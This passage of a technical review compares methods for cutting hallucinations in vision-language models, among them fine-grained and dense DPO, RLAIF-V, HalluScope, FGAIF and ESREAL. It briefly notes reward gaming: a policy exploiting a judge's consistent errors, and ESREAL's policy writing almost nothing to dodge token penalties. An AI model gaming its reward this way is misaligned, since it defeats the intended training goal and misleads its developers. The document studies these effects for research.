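For the sentence-level model, one inaccurate segment makes the whole sentence inaccurate, so "A blue kettle stands on it" would get the same label as the sentence about the invented cup. The effect is limited because few sentences in the dataset are only partly wrong.

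When the segment-level model only had to separate inaccurate segments from the rest, it classified 83.9% of unseen segments correctly, compared with 79.2% of unseen sentences for the sentence-level model. But the researchers gave the segment-level model the boundaries that annotators had drawn. A new response has no such boundaries, so they could not use this model to choose between responses, and they call its accuracy an upper bound. The boundaries may also have given the model clues about the labels, since an annotator who marks off a single phrase has probably noticed something about it.

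Gunjal and colleagues therefore used the sentence-level model for selection. They chose the version with three labels because the two-label version scored analysis very highly and would have favoured descriptions full of it. InstructBLIP generated up to 64 descriptions of a picture, and they kept the one whose sentences the reward model rated least likely to contain hallucinations. Annotators then checked the results on 50 new images. The table gives the share of words in inaccurate segments, excluding analysis.

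| Method | Inaccurate words |
|---|---|
| InstructBLIP, most likely token at each step | 29% |
| Best of 16 descriptions | 18% |
| Best of 64 descriptions | 13% |
| Worst of 64 descriptions | 47% |
| Fine-grained DPO, most likely token at each step | 17% |
| Fine-grained DPO, random sampling | 25% |

Picking the best of 64 descriptions cuts the hallucination rate by 55%. The gap between the best and worst picks also shows that the judge can distinguish InstructBLIP's good descriptions from its bad ones. But the model has to generate all 64 to show the user one, which Gunjal and colleagues call prohibitively slow.

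The same judge also worked on descriptions from other models. Choosing the best of 16 descriptions lowered LLaVA's rate from 19.5% to 16.6% and mPLUG-Owl's from 52.4% to 29.3%. The paper reports the second reduction as 57%, but these figures give 44%.

### Training on segments without pairs

The last two rows of the table come from fine-grained DPO, which trains InstructBLIP on the annotators' labels directly. Unlike ordinary DPO, it needs no pairs and treats every labelled segment as a separate example. For a segment $s$ that follows the context $c$, it first measures how much training has changed the segment's probability:

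$$r = \log \frac{\pi_\theta(s \mid c)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(s \mid c)}$$

Here $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the model before training. The loss is $-\log \sigma(\beta r)$ for an accurate segment and $-\log \sigma(-\beta r)$ for an inaccurate one, with $\beta = 0.5$. Segments of analysis don't contribute to the loss.

Differentiating the loss shows how this relates to reinforcement learning. The update moves the weights along $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(s \mid c)$, just as the policy gradient does, multiplied by

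$$+\beta\,\sigma(-\beta r) \ \text{ if accurate}, \qquad -\beta\,\sigma(\beta r) \ \text{ if inaccurate}$$

This factor acts as the advantage. At the start $r$ is 0, so accurate segments get +0.25 and inaccurate ones get −0.25. Once an inaccurate segment has become ten times less likely, its factor has shrunk to −0.12. Each segment's factor is independent of the other segments' labels, so a false sentence about the toaster doesn't change the factor for a true sentence about the counter.

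Fine-grained DPO cut the hallucination rate from 29% to 17%, a relative reduction of 41%, when the model always took the most likely token. With random sampling, the trained model's rate was 25%. Gunjal and colleagues don't report the original model's rate under random sampling, so it isn't clear how much training helped in that setting.

They also tried treating analysis as inaccurate, and this backfired. The rate was 30% with the most likely tokens and 42% with random sampling. They suspect this is because InstructBLIP often ends its descriptions with a sentence of analysis. Making that sentence less likely also makes the model less likely to stop there, so it continues after it has run out of accurate things to mention.

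The experiment didn't include whole-response DPO on the same descriptions, so it can't show that local credit caused the gain. The researchers also noticed that descriptions had become slightly more generic after training, which their precision measure doesn't penalise.

### Corrections instead of marks

Yu, Yao and colleagues criticize M-HalDetect in *RLHF-V* because marking "blue" as wrong does not teach the model that the kettle is red, so they had their annotators write corrections. The resulting RLHF-V dataset, which Amirloo and colleagues later used, covers about 1,400 prompts. Its responses average 64 words and 2.65 corrected segments. Objects account for 41% of the corrections, positions for 20% and numbers for 17%.

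Ordinary DPO scores the original and the corrected response by adding up the log-probabilities of their tokens. Yu, Yao and colleagues' dense DPO uses a weighted average instead:

$$\log \pi(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{N}\left[\sum_{i \in \text{unchanged}} \log p(y_i) + \gamma \sum_{i \in \text{corrected}} \log p(y_i)\right]$$

$N$ is the number of unchanged tokens plus $\gamma$ times the number of corrected ones, where $\gamma$ is 5. If each word in "A red kettle stands on it" is one token and only "red" was corrected, "red" makes up half of the score, compared with a sixth under equal weights.

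The weighting itself made little difference. Human annotators found hallucinations in 57.5% of the 146 test responses after ordinary DPO on the corrections and in 55.5% after dense DPO, a difference of three responses. Errors in position became rarer and errors in number became more common.

The small gain makes sense because the annotators changed only a few words in each response, which already concentrates most of the credit on those words. As in Amirloo and colleagues' edited pairs, the words before the first change cancel, and the identical words after it nearly cancel.

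Some of the improvement came before the model had seen any feedback. The base model, Muffin, hallucinated in 74.7% of these responses, and fine-tuning on VQAv2, a dataset of short human answers to questions about images, lowered this to 65.1%. The rest of the improvement came from the corrections and dense DPO.

Yu, Yao and colleagues also compared corrections with whole-response rankings by training on 2,200 of the comparisons that Sun and colleagues had collected for LLaVA-RLHF. Just 200 corrections lowered the hallucination rate about as much. This tenfold reduction in data is large, but the two kinds of data differ in more than granularity. The corrections are of responses from the model being trained, while the rankings compare responses from another model. A correction also contains the right answer, unlike a ranking, and takes more work to write.

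They also claim that corrections teach the model not to add objects just because they usually go with a scene. They measured how often models hallucinate ten objects that are common in living rooms, first across all pictures and then in pictures of living rooms. The rate rose from 5.5% to 8.0% for their model and from 23.7% to 34.5% for LLaVA-RLHF. Their model's rise is much smaller in percentage points, but both rates rose by about 45%. Their model therefore hallucinates these objects less in both sets of pictures, but the results don't show that it has unlearned the association.

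### AI detects the errors and rewrites them

Xiao, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting and Mitigating Hallucination in Large Vision Language Models*, replaced the annotators with a chain of models:

1. The model to be improved writes detailed descriptions and answers to reasoning questions.
2. GPT-4V checks the answers sentence by sentence. GPT-4 does the same for the descriptions, using a text list of the objects in each picture and their positions. For every wrong sentence they give the type of error, a reason and a severity from 1 (a minor detail) to 3 (a major error or something entirely made up).
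3. A smaller open model learns to produce the same labels. This is the detector, and it does not need the list of objects.
4. The detector labels many more responses, and LLaVA rewrites each one to remove the errors that the detector found.

Each rewritten response and its original form a pair for DPO. Xiao and colleagues change the loss so that worse responses get a stronger penalty. They average the severity over all sentences, counting correct sentences as 0, and multiply the rejected response's term by the result, $S$:

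$$-\log \sigma\left(\beta\left[\log \frac{\pi_\theta(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)} - S \log \frac{\pi_\theta(\hat{y})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(\hat{y})}\right]\right)$$

Here $y$ is the rewritten response and $\hat{y}$ is the original. Suppose the detector rates the four sentences of the kettle caption 0 for the one about the counter, 1 for the kettle's colour, 2 for the toaster's position and 3 for the cup. Then $S$ is 1.5.

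The judging here is by sentence, but the severity weight $S$ applies to the whole response, so it also affects true sentences. If LLaVA leaves the true opening sentence about the counter unchanged, ordinary DPO makes that sentence neither more nor less likely, because its two terms cancel. With the weight, $1 - S$ times the term remains. At $S = 1.5$ this factor is −0.5, so the update makes the true sentence less likely. If the wrong colour had been the only error, $S$ would be 0.25 and the same sentence would become more likely.

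The table shows that the severity weight changed the results only slightly. Object HalBench applies CHAIR to detailed descriptions. AMBER, another hallucination benchmark, also measures coverage, the share of the objects in a picture that the description mentions. The policy is LLaVA-1.5.

| Training | Object HalBench, responses with a hallucination | AMBER, responses with a hallucination | AMBER coverage |
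|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.3% | 36.4% | 51.0% |
| Rewriting without the detector | 42.1% | 32.4% | 52.1% |
| Coarse feedback from GPT-4V | 17.0% | 27.3% | 53.6% |
| Detector and rewriting, ordinary DPO | 6.7% | 15.5% | 47.8% |
| Detector and rewriting, severity-weighted DPO | 5.3% | 13.4% | 47.3% |

The detector made by far the largest difference. LLaVA could rewrite a response well enough when it was given the locations of the errors, but the training hardly helped when LLaVA had to find them itself.

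The comparison with coarse feedback is harder to interpret because it changes who gives the feedback as well as how detailed it is. Coverage also fell from 53.6% to 47.3%, meaning the model trained on fine-grained feedback mentions less of what is in the image. Some of the drop in hallucination may therefore come from more cautious descriptions.

### Turning a description into yes-or-no questions

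None of these comparisons keeps the judge the same and changes only how much text it judges at once, though *RLAIF-V* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) comes close. Its method uses only open models, and its first author, Tianyu Yu, also led the work on RLHF-V.

The policy generates several responses to the same prompt with the same settings, so that they are similar in style. A language model splits each response into atomic claims and turns each claim into a question, such as "Is the kettle blue?" A vision-language model then answers the questions one at a time. It rejects a claim if it gives "no" a higher probability than "yes". The response's score is minus the number of rejected claims. The kettle caption has four false claims, so a perfect judge would give it −4.

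DPO then trains the model on pairs in which one response scored higher than the other. Short responses contain fewer claims to reject, so the researchers drop pairs whose preferred response is too short, until preferred and rejected responses differ in length by less than one word on average. Although the judging is about as fine-grained as it can be, DPO credits the whole response and doesn't use the scores for individual claims.

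For comparison, they asked the same judge for one overall score per response and kept the rest of the method the same. They also tried a smaller judge (OmniLMM) and the VLFeedback data, in which GPT-4V rates whole responses. People checked how often the preferred response in a pair was at least as good as the other.

| Judge | People agree | Object HalBench, responses with a hallucination | AMBER accuracy |
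|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-NeXT (34 billion parameters), whole response | 66.7% | 53.1% | 73.5% |
| LLaVA-NeXT, claim by claim | 96.7% | 20.6% | 80.5% |
| OmniLMM (12 billion parameters), claim by claim | 90.0% | 33.0% | 75.2% |
| GPT-4V, whole response | 92.3% | 37.9% | 72.8% |

The policy, LLaVA-1.5, started at 54.5% on Object HalBench and 73.5% on AMBER's yes-or-no questions. Training on LLaVA-NeXT's overall scores barely improved these results, while training on the same model's answers about single claims cut the hallucination rate by more than half. Because ties count as agreement, the 66.7% agreement rate may not be far above chance.

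This is good evidence that smaller questions make a judge more reliable, and that this matters even when the credit stays coarse. However, the comparisons don't fully isolate the effect of question size. The prompt for the overall score listed several criteria, so the score also reflected things other than truth. The GPT-4V row differs in its responses as well as its judge, because the responses in VLFeedback come from other models.

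The full method ran for four rounds and reduced LLaVA-1.5's hallucination rate on Object HalBench to 10.5%. Human evaluators, who checked for every kind of hallucination in the same 146-response test used in the RLHF-V experiments, found that the rate fell from 67.1% to 44.5%. OmniLMM's rate also fell, from 52.7% to 35.6%, when it judged its own responses. A model can evidently answer questions about details of a picture that it gets wrong when describing it. One likely reason is that the question comes without the preceding caption, so an earlier mention of a plate can't make a fork seem probable.

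### Labels from edits and probabilities

A trainer can also get labels without asking anyone whether a claim is true. *TLDR* (Fu, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) trained a reward model that scores every token. Its labels come from a procedure that alters descriptions to make them false in ways that are hard to spot. If the procedure changes "red" to "blue" in a correct caption, the position of the error is known exactly, so nobody has to mark it.

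As with Amirloo and colleagues' POVID reward model, the judge may learn to recognise the edit instead of the error. Token-level labels don't remove that risk. Testing the judge on errors that models make by themselves would show whether it has learned to recognise the errors.

Fu and colleagues report several uses for the token scores besides training a policy. Models can use the scores to correct their own responses, and human annotators worked about three times as fast with them.

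Other methods take their scores from probabilities that a model already computes. *Calibrated Self-Rewarding Vision Language Models* (2024) scores each sentence as the model generates it. The score combines the probability that the model gave to the sentence with a measure of how well the sentence fits the image, which comes from CLIP, a model that matches pictures with text. The CLIP measure is needed because a model can give a high probability to a sentence about a fork that isn't in the image.

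In *Token Preference Optimization with Self-Calibrated Visual-Anchored Rewards for Hallucination Mitigation*, Gu, Wang and colleagues compare how likely each token is given the real image and given a corrupted copy. If "red" becomes much less likely when the image is corrupted, the model must have taken the colour from the picture, and the token gets a high reward. "Fork" may stay just as likely, because the word "plate" already makes it likely. This comparison identifies words that depend on the image. That is related to whether the words are true, but a model that misreads a red kettle as blue is also relying on the image.

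### How accurate are the judges?

Judging a given sentence or segment is the easier task. Xiao and colleagues tested their detector on segments they had labelled by hand. It classified 87.3% of them correctly, compared with 63.3% for GPT-4V, which they prompted with two examples. GPT-4V found almost every error, but its precision, recall and accuracy imply that it also flagged about 78% of the correct segments as errors.

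The same calculation implies that the trained detector accepted about 86% of correct segments and 11% of wrong ones. If its mistakes were random, the average marks of correct and wrong segments would differ by about 0.74, or three quarters of the gap a perfect judge would produce.

Finding the errors in running text is harder, because the judge also has to decide where each one begins and ends. *HalluScope* (Jin, Huang and colleagues, 2026) trained detectors for this task from Qwen3-VL, an open vision-language model. Gemini 3 Pro produced the labels for about 28,000 responses by inserting errors into correct answers and marking the existing errors in wrong ones.

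The detectors themselves were trained with reinforcement learning, using GRPO. Most of their reward depends on how well the spans they mark overlap with the labelled ones. This part of the reward is multiplied by $\exp(-(n-m)^2/m)$, where $n$ is the number of marked spans and $m$ the number of labelled ones, so it shrinks if a detector marks too many or too few. A detector that marks six spans in a response with four labelled errors keeps only 37% of this part.

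The main test, MHALO, contains 500 responses from each of four datasets. Two are M-HalDetect and RLHF-V, and the other two consist of geometry and mathematics problems with pictures. The table gives an F1 score for whole spans. A marked span counts as correct if the words it shares with a labelled span make up at least half of the words covered by either span. If the label covers only "blue", marking "blue kettle" counts as correct, but marking "a blue kettle" does not.

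| Judge | M-HalDetect | RLHF-V | Geometry | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalluScope, 8 billion parameters | 45.3 | 43.7 | 67.1 | 74.3 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 41.6 | 40.7 | 47.0 | 62.1 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 36.5 | 43.3 | 48.6 | 66.1 |
| GPT-5 | 31.8 | 41.3 | 38.1 | 49.5 |
| Qwen3-VL before this training | 13.7 | 34.6 | 24.5 | 48.9 |

The judges do much better on mathematics than on descriptions of photographs, where all score below 50. HalluScope's lead is also smallest there. On RLHF-V, HalluScope beats Gemini 3 Flash by less than half a point, even though it was trained on other examples from the same dataset.

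Strict matching explains only part of this, since HalluScope still scores 47.2 on M-HalDetect and 55.2 on RLHF-V under a more lenient F1 that gives partial credit for any overlap. The labels also limit the scores, because M-HalDetect's annotators could leave words unmarked in a busy sentence, and a detector loses points for finding an error they skipped.

Jin and colleagues also tested their detector on captions from HalLoc, a dataset they had not used to train it. The detector found 89.1% of the hallucinations, while GPT-5.5 found 75.7% and Gemini 3 Pro found 69.4%. These percentages seem to measure recall, so a judge could raise its score by marking more text.

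HalluScope's score fell to 71.0% when it had to name the type of error as well as find it. Relations were especially hard for the general-purpose models. GPT-5.5 found 64.2% of the false relations but both found and correctly classified only 31.5%.

People don't fully agree on these labels either. Three annotators checked 100 responses from the test set that Jin and colleagues built for classifying errors. Individually, they judged the labels correct in 80%, 80% and 76% of cases, and by majority vote in 86%. Pairs of annotators agreed 66% to 76% of the time. According to Jin and colleagues, most of the disagreement was about the type of error, not whether there was one. Any judge's scores above the level of human agreement would be hard to interpret on this test.

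Even an imperfect detector can be useful without training the policy. Jin and colleagues showed a model the detector's findings and asked for a new response, up to four times. On AMBER, the share of LLaVA-1.5's responses with a hallucination fell from 33.3% to 20.5%, with no loss of coverage. Qwen3-VL's share fell only from 54.2% to 52.9%. On their own test set, Qwen3-VL's accuracy rose from 68.8% to 81.2%, but telling it only that its answer might be wrong raised accuracy to 76.8%.

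### What a label costs

Xiao and colleagues estimate that 16,000 preference pairs would cost $4,800 with human annotators (30 cents per pair), $1,600 with GPT-4V (10 cents) and $600 with their own detector and rewriting model (just under 4 cents). Sun and colleagues also paid 30 cents per pair for human comparisons of whole responses. The human estimate assumes a little over 20 seconds of work per pair, which seems very little for correcting two or three errors in a paragraph, so human corrections probably cost more.

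RLAIF-V needs no paid annotators or commercial models, but it needs a lot of computing time. Generating and judging the responses for the smaller model took 48 hours on eight A100 processors, or at least 43 seconds of processor time per pair, given 16,000 prompts with at most two pairs each. Training on them took only 6 hours. Checking every claim separately makes the judge reliable, but it is also a large part of the computation.

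These costs matter more for reinforcement learning than for DPO, because every newly sampled response needs a new judgement, while DPO can train on the same labelled pairs several times.

### What DPO results can tell us about reinforcement learning

The four training methods combine judging and credit in different ways.

| Method | What the judge labels | Where the credit goes | Responses |
|---|---|---|---|
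| Fine-grained DPO | segments | each segment separately | fixed |
| Dense DPO | corrected segments | the whole response, with extra weight on corrections | fixed |
| Severity-weighted DPO | sentences | the whole response | fixed |
| RLAIF-V | atomic claims | the whole response | new in each of four rounds |

The evidence about judges carries over most directly to reinforcement learning. RLAIF-V's judge became more reliable when it checked one claim at a time, and that improvement should not depend on which algorithm uses the judge's answers. Jing and Du's FGAIF applies a similar idea before PPO, using AI models to label each sub-sentence.

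There is less evidence on credit. Of these methods, only dense DPO has a direct test of finer credit on the same labels, and the gain was three responses out of 146. But corrected pairs are an unusually easy case, because most of the text is identical in both responses. In GRPO, the sampled captions differ from beginning to end, so no shared text cancels out. Separate credit could therefore help much more in GRPO than in dense DPO, but these experiments can't show whether it does.

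The other big difference is that the responses are fixed. To measure how much this matters, Yu, Zhang and colleagues trained LLaVA-1.5 on the same prompts in three ways. In one, which used the human corrections from RLHF-V, 28.5% of the model's descriptions on Object HalBench contained a hallucination. In another, which used LLaVA-1.5's own responses and AI labels, 10.1% did.

In the third run, they kept the AI-labelled pairs but used the human-corrected texts as the preferred responses. These texts were more accurate, but the rate rose back to 25.7%. The researchers suspect that the model learned superficial differences between the two kinds of text. They also note that the RLHF-V responses come from models whose mistakes differ from LLaVA-1.5's.

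Reinforcement learning avoids this mismatch because the judge scores what the current policy has just generated. *Improving Vision-language Models with Perception-centric Process Reward Models* (2026) uses a trained judge within GRPO to mark the hallucinated tokens in each sampled response, then lowers the advantage of those tokens.

A judge that scores new samples during training must be more reliable than one that labels a fixed dataset. A policy that keeps sampling can exploit the judge's consistent mistakes, whereas the number of bad labels in a fixed dataset doesn't grow.

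But new samples can also expose errors that are missing from a fixed dataset. When Gunjal and colleagues penalised analysis, their model apparently began to write past its usual ending and invent things there. Fine-grained DPO could not correct this, because no annotator had labelled those longer descriptions. In reinforcement learning, the policy would have generated them during training, and a competent judge would have marked the new errors.

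## Does reinforcement learning with segment-level AI feedback beat a whole-response reward?

Rewarding parts of a response during reinforcement learning came to vision-language models from text-only ones. Wu, Hu and colleagues introduced the method in 2023 in *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*. According to a summary by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, they did so because people struggle to compare long outputs that mix several kinds of fault, which makes the rewards unreliable. Their annotators instead marked each faulty stretch of text and the kind of fault, such as a false or an irrelevant statement. The researchers trained one reward model per kind of fault, and some models scored the text more often than others, for example once per sub-sentence instead of once per sentence. They then trained the policy on these scores with PPO. SourcePulse's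 *FineGrainedRLHF*, a description of the released code, reports improvements in long-form question answering and detoxification.

FGAIF keeps this design but replaces the annotators with AI models. It appeared as a preprint in 2024, and Jing and Du published it in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in 2025.

### From atomic facts to labels

The policy first describes 3,500 MSCOCO photographs in detail. Jing and Du then turn each description into labels:

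1. They split the description into sub-sentences.
2. ChatGPT lists the atomic facts in each sub-sentence and sorts them into objects, attributes and relations. Its instructions contain five worked examples. In one, a red velvet couch with a cat lying on it becomes two objects, two attributes and one relation.
3. LLaVA 1.5 looks at the photograph and checks one fact at a time.
4. Each sub-sentence gets a label for each of the three kinds of fact. The label is 1 if at least one fact of that kind is false, 0 if all of them are true, and 2 if there are none.
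5. Three reward models with 13 billion parameters each learn to predict the labels, one model per kind of hallucination. Each makes its prediction at the last token of a sub-sentence.

After this, PPO no longer needs ChatGPT or LLaVA 1.5, because the reward models can score any new description.

LLaVA 1.5 also hallucinates, but Jing and Du argue that it does so less when it only has to give a short judgment on one fact. The RLAIF-V experiments support this. However, Jing and Du don't report how often the labels are right, and one wrongly rejected fact is enough to mislabel a true sub-sentence, so false alarms become more likely as the number of facts grows. If LLaVA 1.5 wrongly rejects 5% of true facts, independently of one another, it will label a sub-sentence with four true object facts a "hallucination" with probability $1 - 0.95^4$, or about 19%.

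### Where the penalties land

At the last token of sub-sentence $i$, Jing and Du give the policy the reward

$$R_i = -\left(w_{\text{obj}}\,v_{i,\text{obj}} + w_{\text{att}}\,v_{i,\text{att}} + w_{\text{rel}}\,v_{i,\text{rel}}\right)$$

and every other token gets 0. Each $v$ is the verdict of the object, attribute or relation model on the sub-sentence, and each $w$ is the weight of that model. A sub-sentence can therefore only lose points.

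Take a caption of the kettle photograph with two parts:

| Sub-sentence | Object | Attribute | Relation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A blue kettle stands on the counter, | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| and a cup sits next to the toaster. | 1 | 2 (no fact) | 1 |

If all weights are 1 and a missing fact carries no penalty, the first part gets a reward of −1 and the second gets −2.

Jing and Du do not give the weights or explain how the label 2 becomes a reward. Treating it as 0 would make sense. If the formula used 2 directly, the second part would lose 4 points instead of 2. A harmless remark that states no facts would lose 6, twice as much as a sub-sentence that is wrong about an object, an attribute and a relation. Anyone reproducing the method has to settle this first.

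### Does it matter when the penalties arrive?

Suppose PPO's value function expects the first part to lose 0.5 points and the second to lose 1, so it predicts −1.5 at the start and −1 after the first part. Jing and Du follow Sun and colleagues' version of PPO. If they kept its setting of $\lambda = 1$, the advantage at the start of each part is the sum of all rewards still to come, minus the prediction:

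- First part: −3 − (−1.5) = −1.5
- Second part: −2 − (−1) = −1

The first part gets the more negative advantage even though it contains fewer errors, because it also takes the blame for the cup.

If the same 3-point penalty is instead applied all at once at the last token, a perfect value function still accounts for the point lost for the blue kettle, so after the first part it predicts a total of −2. The second part's advantage is −3 − (−2) = −1, as before, and the first part's is still −1.5.

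This holds for any response. Write $R_{<t}$ for the penalties already incurred before token $t$, $R_{\geq t}$ for those still to come, and $V_t$ for the expected value of $R_{\geq t}$. With one score at the end, the advantage is

$$(R_{<t} + R_{\geq t}) - (R_{<t} + V_t) = R_{\geq t} - V_t$$

which is also the advantage with separate penalties. The result requires equal totals, no discounting of later rewards and a perfect value function.

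Dense rewards in PPO therefore help only to the extent that the value function is imperfect. In practice it is, and a single score makes accurate prediction harder, because the value function must include the penalty for the blue kettle in its prediction until the end of the response. With separate penalties, it only has to predict the rewards still to come. GRPO has no value function, so separate scores could make a larger difference there.

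### FGAIF against LLaVA-RLHF

FGAIF trained its policy with PPO on 14,000 MSCOCO photographs, all with the prompt "Describe this image in detail." The table compares the result with LLaVA-RLHF at the same size (7 billion parameters), the model without reinforcement learning, and a version of FGAIF with one coarse reward model.

| Measure | No reinforcement learning | LLaVA-RLHF | One coarse reward model | FGAIF |
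|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMHal-Bench rating | 1.76 | 2.04 | 2.41 | 3.09 |
| MMHal-Bench hallucination rate | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.60 | 0.36 |
| POPE F1 | 81.0 | 81.5 | 81.4 | 83.4 |
| CHAIR<sub>i</sub> | 4.8 | 4.6 | 4.7 | 3.9 |
| CHAIR<sub>s</sub> | 7.0 | 7.0 | 7.0 | 6.2 |
| FaithScore | 89.1 | 89.3 | 89.5 | 91.2 |

The model without reinforcement learning has the same MMHal-Bench results that Sun and colleagues reported for their model before PPO. Both systems therefore probably started from the same fine-tuned weights, which makes the comparison fairer than most.

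The gain on MMHal-Bench is large. FGAIF hallucinates in about 35 of the 96 responses and LLaVA-RLHF in about 65. But the benchmark rewards caution. MiniGPT-4, an older model, does better than FGAIF in the same tests, with a rating of 3.39 and a hallucination rate of 0.24 (about 23 responses), although its F1 on POPE is only 74.5.

On LLaVA-Bench, FGAIF scores 100.1 overall and LLaVA-RLHF scores 94.1. Most of the difference comes from detailed descriptions, where FGAIF leads 93.6 to 79.0. On complex questions the two are almost level, at 110.0 and 109.5. This pattern fits the training, which used only the prompt for detailed descriptions.

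Jing and Du write that FGAIF beats LLaVA-RLHF on every metric, but in their POPE results LLaVA-RLHF is more accurate on the adversarial questions. They also report how often each model answers "yes". Half of the questions are about absent objects, so a model's rate of wrong "yes" answers on those questions equals its overall "yes" rate minus its accuracy, plus 50 percentage points.

| POPE questions | Accuracy, LLaVA-RLHF | Accuracy, FGAIF | Absent objects confirmed, LLaVA-RLHF | Absent objects confirmed, FGAIF |
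|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 84.8% | 87.0% | 4.8% | 8.9% |
| Popular | 83.3% | 84.0% | 8.5% | 14.1% |
| Adversarial | 80.7% | 79.6% | 13.3% | 21.3% |

On all three kinds of POPE question, FGAIF hallucinates more often than LLaVA-RLHF, answering "yes" when asked about objects that are absent. Its F1 score is still higher because it recognises about 82% of the objects that are present, compared with 75% for LLaVA-RLHF. FGAIF's answers are also more balanced between "yes" and "no" than those of LLaVA-RLHF, which leans towards "no".

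Shorter answers do not explain FGAIF's lead on CHAIR and FaithScore, since its responses have an average length of 60.2 and LLaVA-RLHF's average 58.8. But neither metric counts omissions, and Jing and Du don't report recall. In one of their two example captions, the 13-billion-parameter LLaVA describes a seagull on a pier that looks out at a lighthouse and a boat. FGAIF's caption, which mentions a seagull on a concrete ledge near a lighthouse, avoids LLaVA's errors but also contains less detail.

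LLaVA-RLHF and FGAIF share a starting point, but LLaVA-RLHF learned from human comparisons and rule-based rewards on varied prompts, while FGAIF learned from AI labels on a single prompt. FGAIF's lead could therefore come from the labels or the training data as well as from the finer-grained reward.

### One coarse reward model with AI labels

Jing and Du ran a closer test by replacing their three reward models with a single one that scored the whole response. They trained it on AI-annotated data too, and otherwise followed Sun and colleagues' procedure.

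The coarse version achieves about half of FGAIF's improvement in the MMHal-Bench rating, raising it from 1.76 to 2.41, while FGAIF raises it to 3.09. It achieves less than a quarter of FGAIF's improvement in the hallucination rate and only about a ninth of the improvement on CHAIR<sub>i</sub>.

The gap on MMHal-Bench is too large to be explained by the choice of questions. The coarse version hallucinates in about 58 of the 96 responses, 23 more than FGAIF. If the questions were independent draws, the standard deviation of that difference would be about 7 responses. The CHAIR<sub>s</sub> scores are much closer, differing by 0.8 percentage points, or 8 captions for 1,000 photographs. That is less than the standard deviation of about 11 captions from the same calculation.

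Neither calculation accounts for differences between training runs. Reinforcement learning can give different results with different random seeds, and Jing and Du report no repeated runs. They also don't report how long the coarse version's responses were, so longer responses alone could explain its worse CHAIR score.

If the results hold up, they show that FGAIF's whole package works better than a single AI-trained score. They don't isolate the density of the reward, because several other things changed with it:

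- FGAIF judges objects, attributes and relations separately, while the coarse model gives one verdict on everything.
- FGAIF uses three reward models with 13 billion parameters each, and the coarse version uses one.
- A description with six sub-sentences gives FGAIF's reward models 18 labels to learn from. If the coarse model learned from pairs, as Sun and colleagues' did, it got one label for every two descriptions.
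- FGAIF's penalties add up over sub-sentences and error types. Unless the researchers rescaled the rewards, the KL penalty may have held the policy back less in FGAIF than in the coarse version.

Dense rewards alone were evidently not enough to beat the coarse version, since FGAIF without its object reward model still had two dense rewards but scored slightly lower, at 2.31 on MMHal-Bench.

A cleaner experiment could keep all three of FGAIF's reward models, add up their penalties and deliver the sum at the last token. This would need no new labels or reward models. The total penalty for a given response would be the same in both versions, and only its timing would differ. Given the result for a perfect value function, the gap between the two versions might be much smaller than the one between 2.41 and 3.09.

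### Penalties from a reconstructed picture

ESREAL gets its rewards by comparing images, without a language model that checks claims. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Exploiting Semantic Reconstruction to Mitigate Hallucinations in Vision-Language Models*, give the policy's caption to an image generator and look for differences between the generated image and the original photograph. If the caption mentions a cup that isn't in the photograph, the generated image will probably contain one.

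The generator, SDXL Turbo, makes four pictures per caption to reduce the effect of chance. An object detector, Grounding DINO, then finds what the caption's phrases describe in the new pictures and looks for the same things in the original. ESREAL calculates three penalties from the matches.

**Objects.** A phrase that the detector finds only in the new picture gets −1. In the kettle caption, this would be "cup".

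**Attributes.** CLIP compares the region around an object in the two pictures. If the similarity is $s$, the penalty is $(s-1)/2$. A blue kettle in place of a red one might have a similarity of 0.7, which gives a penalty of $-0.15$.

**Relations.** When a sentence relates two objects with a word such as "left", ESREAL draws an arrow from one object to the other, both in the photograph and in a picture drawn from the caption. The penalty is $(\cos\phi - 1)/2$, where $\phi$ is the angle between the two arrows. In this example, the arrow from the toaster to the kettle points left in the photograph and right in the drawn picture, so the cosine is −1 and the word "left" receives a penalty of −1.

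The relation penalty applies to exactly the word that is wrong. The attribute penalty is less precise because it applies to the phrase that the detector matched, which may just be "kettle". It also slightly penalizes accurate mentions of the kettle, because no caption specifies every detail of a kettle's appearance and the two regions are therefore never identical.

A policy could avoid all three penalties by mentioning nothing. To prevent this, ESREAL adds a reward at the end of the caption, which rises with the CLIP similarity of the two complete pictures. PPO trains on the combination

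$$r_t = \alpha\,(p_{\text{obj}} + p_{\text{att}} + p_{\text{rel}}) + (1-\alpha)\, r_{\text{rec}}\,\mathbb{I}(t=T) - \beta \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid c_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid c_t)}$$

where $r_{\text{rec}}$ is the whole-picture reward, $T$ is the position of the last token, $\mathbb{I}(t=T)$ is 1 at that position and 0 everywhere else, and the final term is the KL penalty.

Kim, Kim and colleagues tested this on three models with photographs from the Stanford Image Paragraph dataset. With training, the share of captions with a hallucinated object fell from 64% to 43% for LLaVA 1.5, from 48% to 35% for InstructBLIP and from 67% to 62% for mPLUG-Owl2. Coverage, the share of objects in the pictures that the model mentioned, fell from 45% to 42% for LLaVA and from 36% to 34% for InstructBLIP, and stayed at 44% for mPLUG-Owl2, although they write that it improved.

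They also trained InstructBLIP with only some of the rewards. GPT-4V then counted the hallucinations per caption on 200 pictures.

| Reward | Objects | Attributes | Relations | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.23 | 0.14 | 1.05 | 2.42 |
| Whole-picture reward only | 1.15 | 0.10 | 1.01 | 2.26 |
| Token penalties only | 0.68 | 0.04 | 1.40 | 2.12 |
| Both | 0.80 | 0.06 | 0.64 | 1.49 |

The whole-picture reward alone achieves about a sixth of the full improvement. As in FGAIF's coarse comparison, both the judge and the density of the reward change. A similarity score for two whole pictures may barely change because of a small cup, while the object penalty is specific to the cup. Giving the sum of the token penalties at the end would have separated the two effects here as well.

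With the token penalties alone, the policy learned to write as little as possible, so its low counts of object and attribute errors are misleading. CIDEr, which measures similarity to human captions, was 3.83, compared with 7.85 with both rewards. Relation errors rose to 1.40 per caption, which is surprising for such short captions. The researchers' explanation is that the whole-picture reward catches interactions between objects that their relation penalty ignores.

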